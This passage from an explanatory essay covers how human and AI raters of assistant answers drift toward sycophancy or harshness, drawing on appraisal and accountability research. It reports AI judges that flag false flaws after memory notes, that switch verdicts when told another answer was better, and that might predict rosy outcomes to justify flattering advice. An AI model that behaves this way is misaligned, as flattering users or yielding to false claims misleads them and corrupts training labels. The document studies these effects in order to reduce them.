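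This effect can be large in language models. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models that could keep notes about a user between conversations. In some conversations, the user described a setback, such as a failed exam, caused by feedback that had let errors through, and complained of having been reassured instead of corrected. The model wrote itself a note, then judged work the user presented in a new conversation, with that note in its memory.

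The notes made every model harsher towards good work. The models claimed to find flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments without the notes, but with them the rate rose to 64.5% for Sonnet 5, 60.5% for Opus 4.7, 53.9% for Fable 5 and 45.8% for Opus 4.8. All five models also gave fully correct mathematical proofs lower grades. When Opus 4.7 compared two poems and believed that the user had written the better one, it preferred that poem 24% of the time with the notes and 55% without them.

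Requests for kindness had the opposite effect. After a user described a painful event and asked for empathy, the models became 26 to 35 percentage points more likely to prefer the user's poem when it was the weaker one. Sonnet 4.6 missed 29.3% of incorrect mathematical solutions, up from 22.0%. The shift towards harshness was more consistent. It was statistically significant in all 15 of Liang and colleagues' comparisons on good work, while the shift towards kindness was significant in 14 of 20.

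The critics in this experiment were models rather than people, and they responded to a note about one user's wishes rather than to an assigned role. About 92% of the notes on rigour contained an explicit rule for judging the user's work, compared with 48% of those on empathy, which may explain part of the difference in consistency. The experiment still shows that a general demand for rigour can change a judge's standard without making the judgments more accurate.

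False alarms matter most when most answers are good. Suppose 30 of 100 answers contain a serious fault, and a critical role raises the share of these faults that a rater finds from 50% to 80%. The rater now catches 24 faulty answers instead of 15. But if the rater's false alarm rate rises as much as Opus 4.7's did, from about 1% to 60%, the rater also objects to 42 of the 70 sound answers instead of about one, and nearly two-thirds of all the objections are wrong.

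The wording of the role could prevent some of this. For preference data, the role of inspector seems safer than that of devil's advocate, because an inspector has to look for a fault but may report that there isn't one, while a devil's advocate has to object. The rater could be instructed to name the most serious error in an answer and quote the passage that contains it, or to state that he found none. He could also answer a separate question about tone, so that he doesn't have to treat kindness as a fault.

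The company could check whether the role works by giving raters two versions of the lunch plan that differ only in whether food and delivery cost $11 or $6. For each version, raters would choose between an encouraging reply and a discouraging one. A good critic should choose the discouraging reply at $11 and the encouraging one at $6. If the role makes raters choose the discouraging reply for both, it has only replaced a bias toward encouragement with a bias toward discouragement.

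## Would holding raters accountable help?

A rater with an assigned role knows what to look for, but he may still do the job carelessly or choose whatever seems safe. Accountability, the expectation that he will have to justify his judgment to someone, could give him a reason to take care. A rater who expects to explain why he preferred the soft answer about the lunch plan may do the subtraction before choosing.

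*Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers's chapter on managing intelligence analysts, breaks accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under which rules and with what consequences. It matters here whom a rater answers to. A rater who had to answer to the owner of the lunch business would have a reason to be gentle, while one who had to answer to an accountant would have a reason to find the $2 loss.

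### Answering to the person rated

In a study of workplace appraisals, *Accountability forces in performance appraisal*, Klimoski and Inks (1990) had people rate a subordinate. Some raters expected to meet him, some expected to give him written feedback, and some were not accountable to him. Fredholm (1998), in *Effects of Dual Accountability and Purpose of Appraisal on Accuracy*, reports that raters who expected a meeting gave significantly higher ratings than those who weren't accountable. Some raters had also seen the subordinate's self-assessment. They rated him highest when it was favorable and lowest when it was unfavorable.

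This leniency seems to depend on the work being poor. *Effects of Feedback Accountability and Self-Rating Information on Employee Appraisals*, the 2007 experiment with business students, found that expecting to give feedback raised ratings of poor work but had no significant effect on ratings of good work. *Accountability Forces in Performance Appraisal* (2002), an experiment with 261 students, found that a subordinate's self-appraisal changed the ratings of poor performers but not of good ones. Being lenient only toward poor work narrows the gap between its scores and those of good work. A similar habit in preference data could produce a reward tilt.

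Raters are also more generous when a low rating would hurt someone. Fredholm cites several studies in which ratings used for decisions such as pay were significantly higher than ratings of the same people collected only for feedback or research. The effect was stronger in real organizations than in laboratories, perhaps because an experiment can't easily reproduce the pressure of deciding a colleague's salary. In a 1987 study by Longenecker and colleagues, many executives said they had inflated ratings to avoid a confrontation. Executives in the study generally didn't consider such distortions errors.

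Outside raters of AI answers are more like people who rate for research, since they never meet the user and their choices don't affect anybody's pay. If a company made them answerable to users by letting users see and dispute their ratings, they would probably rate more leniently.

### Supervisors who pass failing trainees

Doctors who supervise trainees have a duty to be frank, but some still pass trainees who don't meet the required standard, a problem that medical educators call "failure to fail". In *Keeping mum in clinical supervision*, a review of research on the mum effect, Scarff, Bearman and colleagues argue that a supervisor may judge a trainee correctly and still not communicate that judgment in a rating, a written comment or a conversation. This would help explain why attempts to solve the problem, including training for supervisors, have brought only limited improvements. Supervisors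 are accountable to their profession and indirectly to future patients, but they have to deal with the trainee in person.

Scarff and colleagues suggest collecting many low-stakes assessments from different supervisors and having a panel deliver bad results. They also suggest that one poor result should prompt a closer look at the trainee's other assessments. If people tend to hold back bad news, the few poor results they do report deserve more attention than a simple count would give them. Scarff and colleagues call these ideas speculative and didn't test them.

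The suggestion about single poor results would change how a developer combines labels. Suppose five raters judge the lunch plan answers, each has a 30% chance of noticing the loss, and only those who notice it choose the correction. A majority would choose the correction 16% of the time, but at least one rater would choose it 83% of the time. A developer could send split decisions to an expert instead of discarding the minority vote. Some lone votes would be careless clicks, so the expert would waste some time. But the method would help whether the other raters had held back or had missed the loss.

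### Answering to someone whose views are known

Accountability to a superior can make ratings more accurate. In *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (Mero and Motowidlo, 1995), 247 students rated videotaped work in a simulated office job. Some had to justify their ratings to the experimenter, and others rated anonymously. According to Fredholm, the accountable students paid more attention and took more and better notes. The most accurate ratings came from accountable students who had no hint of what ratings their "supervisor" wanted.

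The researchers gave other students a hint, telling them that earlier ratings had been too low, that they had been too high to tell good work from bad, or that women had consistently received lower ratings than men. Accountable students were more likely than anonymous ones to adjust their ratings as the hint implied, except when the hint was about women. They had become more responsive to the person they answered to, whether that person wanted accuracy or generosity.

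Raters can also become too harsh when they know the views of the person they answer to. In a 1994 experiment by Corrigan that Fredholm describes, some raters heard that the supervisor they answered to thought the work "poor and ineffective". They were less accurate than raters who weren't accountable or hadn't heard an opinion.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found a similar pattern in opinions about social issues. In a 1983 experiment, he told some people that their views would stay anonymous and others that they would have to justify them to a liberal, a conservative or someone whose views they didn't know. Only the people who had to justify themselves to someone with unknown views thought in a more complex way. Those who knew their listener's politics tended to express opinions that the listener would share. Tetlock argued that people avoid unnecessary mental work. An opinion the listener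 shares is easy to defend, but people who can't guess the listener's view have to anticipate objections, so they examine their own reasoning.

The effect of accountability also depends on when people learn of it. In another experiment from 1983, participants read evidence from a murder trial and judged how likely the defendant was to be guilty. The order of the evidence influenced people who didn't have to justify their judgment and people who learned only after reading that they would have to, but not those who knew beforehand.

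Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on when accountability weakens a bias, has no effect on it or strengthens it. Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. In the form that does, people know before they decide that they will answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

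A company would find this hard to arrange. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that most laboratory experiments hide what the evaluators regard as a good procedure, whereas real organizations teach newcomers their rules. People who know the rules may follow accepted practice to look competent, even if the practice is bad. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agency staff in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasize information acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

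Raters often work from written guidelines, which reveal much about their employer's views. If the employer asks for a warm, supportive assistant, a rater can defend the soft answer about the lunch plan by quoting the guidelines. If the guidelines require an answer to state clearly any error that would change the user's decision, a rater who wants to conform has reason to prefer the correction. Accountability to the employer could therefore reduce sycophancy, but only if the employer has written the guidelines to discourage it.

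Fredholm's own experiment suggests that answering to a second person can improve ratings even when the rater still has to face the person rated. Participants watched a video of a lecture, and all expected to discuss their ratings with the lecturer in person. Some also expected a faculty representative to review the ratings, and others expected to explain them to that representative in person. The more accountable participants felt to the representative, the closer the overall level of their ratings was to the correct one. A demonstrator who pictures a hopeful user might likewise write more plainly if he expected an accountant to ask why he had left the loss until the end.

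### What the usual checks reward

Companies can check raters by comparing their choices with those of colleagues, including test questions with set answers, or having a reviewer apply the written guidelines. They can also screen workers before they start. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), a study of how reliable preference labels are, used the research platform Prolific to recruit raters who were fluent in English and had an approval rate of at least 95%. Software looked for suspicious response patterns, and the form checked that written explanations were long and varied enough. Such checks can catch bots and careless workers, but they wouldn't catch a careful worker who always prefers the gentler answer.

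Raters often disagree. Wu's participants made the same choice as the original workers in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset only 56.1% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers had agreed with those workers about 63% of the time. A company that sees such figures may decide to pay raters for agreeing with each other.

Suppose a rater earns 10 cents whenever his choice matches a randomly chosen colleague's, and 60% of raters choose the soft answer about the lunch plan. The soft choice then earns an average of 6 cents and the correction earns 4. Raters who only slightly prefer the correction may switch once they notice that the soft choice pays more, and every switch makes it more profitable for the rest. The last column below applies the simplified model from the section on formal models, with an assistant that gives soft answers 30% of the time before optimization and an optimization strength of 1.

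| Raters choosing the soft answer | Average bonus for the soft answer | Average bonus for the correction | Chance that two raters agree | Assistant's soft answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 cents | 4 cents | 52% | 39% |
| 80% | 8 cents | 2 cents | 68% | 63% |
| 90% | 9 cents | 1 cent | 82% | 79% |

The company would see agreement rise from 52% to 82% and might think its data had improved, although no rater had changed their mind about the plan. If 60% of raters had chosen the correction at the start, the same bonus would have pushed the others towards the correction. Paying for agreement strengthens whichever choice is already more common. Tetlock and Mellers describe similar herding among mutual fund managers, who stay close to the consensus because "they can't fire all of us". Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn that checks based on agreement do not remove a bias that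 raters share.

Test questions avoid this problem if their preset answers are right. A company could mix in some pairs of responses where an expert has confirmed the user's error, and pay raters for choosing the correction. In a 1993 experiment by Salvemini and colleagues that Fredholm describes, offering money for accurate ratings reduced bias and increased accuracy. Those ratings had no consequences for the people rated, so the experiment is fairly close to paid annotation. The test questions would also have to include sound plans, or raters would learn that choosing the harsher answer always earns the payment.

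Heavy fines for missing a flaw could make raters suspicious of every encouraging answer, just as assigning them a critical role could. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of three forecasters who are equally good at distinguishing countries that are developing nuclear weapons from those that aren't. The one who most fears missing a real case raises the most false alarms.

### Asking raters for reasons

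A reviewer could tell from a written reason whether the rater had noticed the $2 loss, if the reason describes what really led to the choice. Wu's experiment raises doubts about whether such reasons do. Each of the 50 raters compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF and explained half of their choices. On four of the 20 trials, the page where raters wrote their explanation showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

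Raters pointed out the swap in 18 of 200 cases, or 9%, and 39 of the 50 raters missed all four of their swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and first demonstrated it with photographs of faces. In one of Wu's examples, a rater had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name "morning star" by referring to Venus. The answer swapped in for it wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the rater praised its "specific and accurate information".

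In 42 of the 182 unnoticed swaps, raters justified the swapped answer by citing its content. In 69, they gave reasons that fitted the answer they had originally chosen. In the other 71, their explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

The results are weaker evidence against asking raters for written reasons than the 91% failure rate suggests. More than a third of these explanations still reflected the original choice, so some raters may have remembered their reasons and barely looked at the page. Others may have noticed something wrong and not complained, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps during or after the task. Raters also couldn't see both answers while they wrote, as they often can on professional platforms.

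But the 42 explanations that defended the wrong answer would be hard for a reviewer to spot. Explanations written after unnoticed swaps did not differ from genuine ones in length or writing time. If people can sincerely justify a choice they didn't make, a rater who picked the soft answer because it felt kinder could sincerely write that it was better organized.

Wu also tested how wrong labels affect reward models by reversing some at random before training. Reversing about 16% of the labels for a small model, or 33% for a larger one, halved the average difference in score between preferred and rejected answers. Yet with 10% reversed, the small model's accuracy on other comparisons fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer can't rely on accuracy to reveal bad labels. Choice blindness doesn't itself reverse labels, because a company can record the choice before it asks for a reason.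 But a shared preference for softness might be even harder to detect than reversed labels, since the comparisons used to measure accuracy would contain the same preference.

It may be better to ask raters for reasons before they choose. Wu suggests requiring raters to state their criteria before committing to a choice, which fits Tetlock's finding that people should know in advance that they will be held accountable. For the lunch plan, the form could ask which fact the user most needs and where each answer states it, then ask which answer is better. A rater who has just written "loses $2 a lunch, last paragraph" would find it harder to ignore the fault. Wu did not test such a form.

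AI judges have a similar weakness when they know what somebody wants to hear. Wu had 15 language models choose between two answers, then told them that the other answer was much better and that they should reconsider. Among the 13 models that received the test as intended, the median model switched 91.4% of the time. Most of the models were much better at noticing the error when Wu calmly told them they had chosen the other answer. But DeepSeek-R1 accepted this false claim in 51.7% of cases when its first reply gave only its choice, compared with 1.5% when it also gave its reasons.

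### Judging answers by what happens later

A company can hold a rater responsible for how he reached a judgment, such as whether he checked the user's figures (process accountability), or for whether the judgment proved right (outcome accountability). According to Patil and colleagues, experiments tend to favour process accountability, which makes people analyze information more thoroughly and makes them less inclined to keep investing in a failing project. People also know what they have to do when they answer for their methods, whereas answering for results may make them too anxious to think flexibly.

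The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. Patil and colleagues note that researchers often interviewed participants who answered for their methods, which may have made them feel respected, while those who answered for outcomes sometimes just received a bonus. One study also found that outcome accountability improved performance on tasks that needed an overall judgment but worsened it on simple analytical ones. Rating advice about the lunch plan takes both analysis, to subtract $11 from $9, and overall judgment, to decide whether an answer gives the loss enough prominence.

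Later outcomes can also improve the labels directly. With hindsight feedback, people judge an answer after seeing its consequences. RLHS, a method proposed in 2025, simulates those consequences so that nobody has to wait for real ones. A rater might read that the owner followed the soft answer, signed a lease, sold 2,000 lunches in the first month and lost $4,000. The rater would no longer need to spot the error or guess whether the owner had wanted to hear about it, and any sympathy for him would now be a reason to prefer the correction.

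The developer would have to choose carefully which outcome to judge raters by. Tetlock and Mellers warn that judging intelligence analysts by how satisfied policymakers are could encourage "sycophantic attitude shifting" in support of politicians' mistaken views. A user's satisfaction could be misleading in the same way. After a week, the owner might still be delighted with his new kitchen, so the money he has lost is a better measure than his satisfaction.

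Several problems that Tetlock and Mellers list for judging forecasts also apply to judging advice. If the owner believes the correction and gives up the plan, the loss never happens, and he may remember only that the assistant discouraged him. A sound business can fail because its biggest client moves away. A business that loses money on every sale can look healthy until the savings run out, so it also matters how long one waits before judging the advice.

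Simulating what would probably happen after each answer could solve some of these problems, but raters would then depend on whatever wrote the simulation. A sycophantic model might predict that the lunches sell well and delivery costs soon fall, and raters who saw that outcome would think the soft answer was wise.

### Auditing raters' working conditions

Developers can also look for influences that affect many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit for the effects of prolonged strain, such as the strain of reading about abuse or self-harm. They suspect that strained raters come to prefer answers that give immediate comfort and unconditional validation and are slow to redirect the user. Such raters would push preference data further toward soft answers even if they weren't reluctant to criticize anyone.

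If each rating had a time stamp and a code for the rater, an auditor could check whether raters' choices drift during a work session, and whether many raters' choices change together when the company revises its instructions or sends them more distressing material. If choices stayed stable after the auditor allowed for changes in topics, models and instructions, that would count against the hypothesis.

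Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the possible effect with invented figures. If raters make a fifth of their judgments under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, that answer's overall share rises by three percentage points. Shared conditions also reduce how much independent information a large workforce provides. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their judgments are about as informative as those of 48 unconnected raters. Nobody has directly measured this correlation among people who rate AI answers.

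The hypothesis is also untested. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderators and people who label harmful material, and much less comes from raters who compare answers. Only companies hold the records needed to test whether raters' preferences change with exposure. Outsiders can test whether a finished model is unusually comforting when users are in distress, but the developer may have intended this.

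A company could use the same records to test how its own checks affect raters. It could introduce a bonus for agreement in a randomly chosen half of its teams, then compare how often each half picked the soft answer when an expert had confirmed the user's mistake. If the teams with the bonus picked it more often, that would show the bonus was making raters softer, even as their agreement scores improved.
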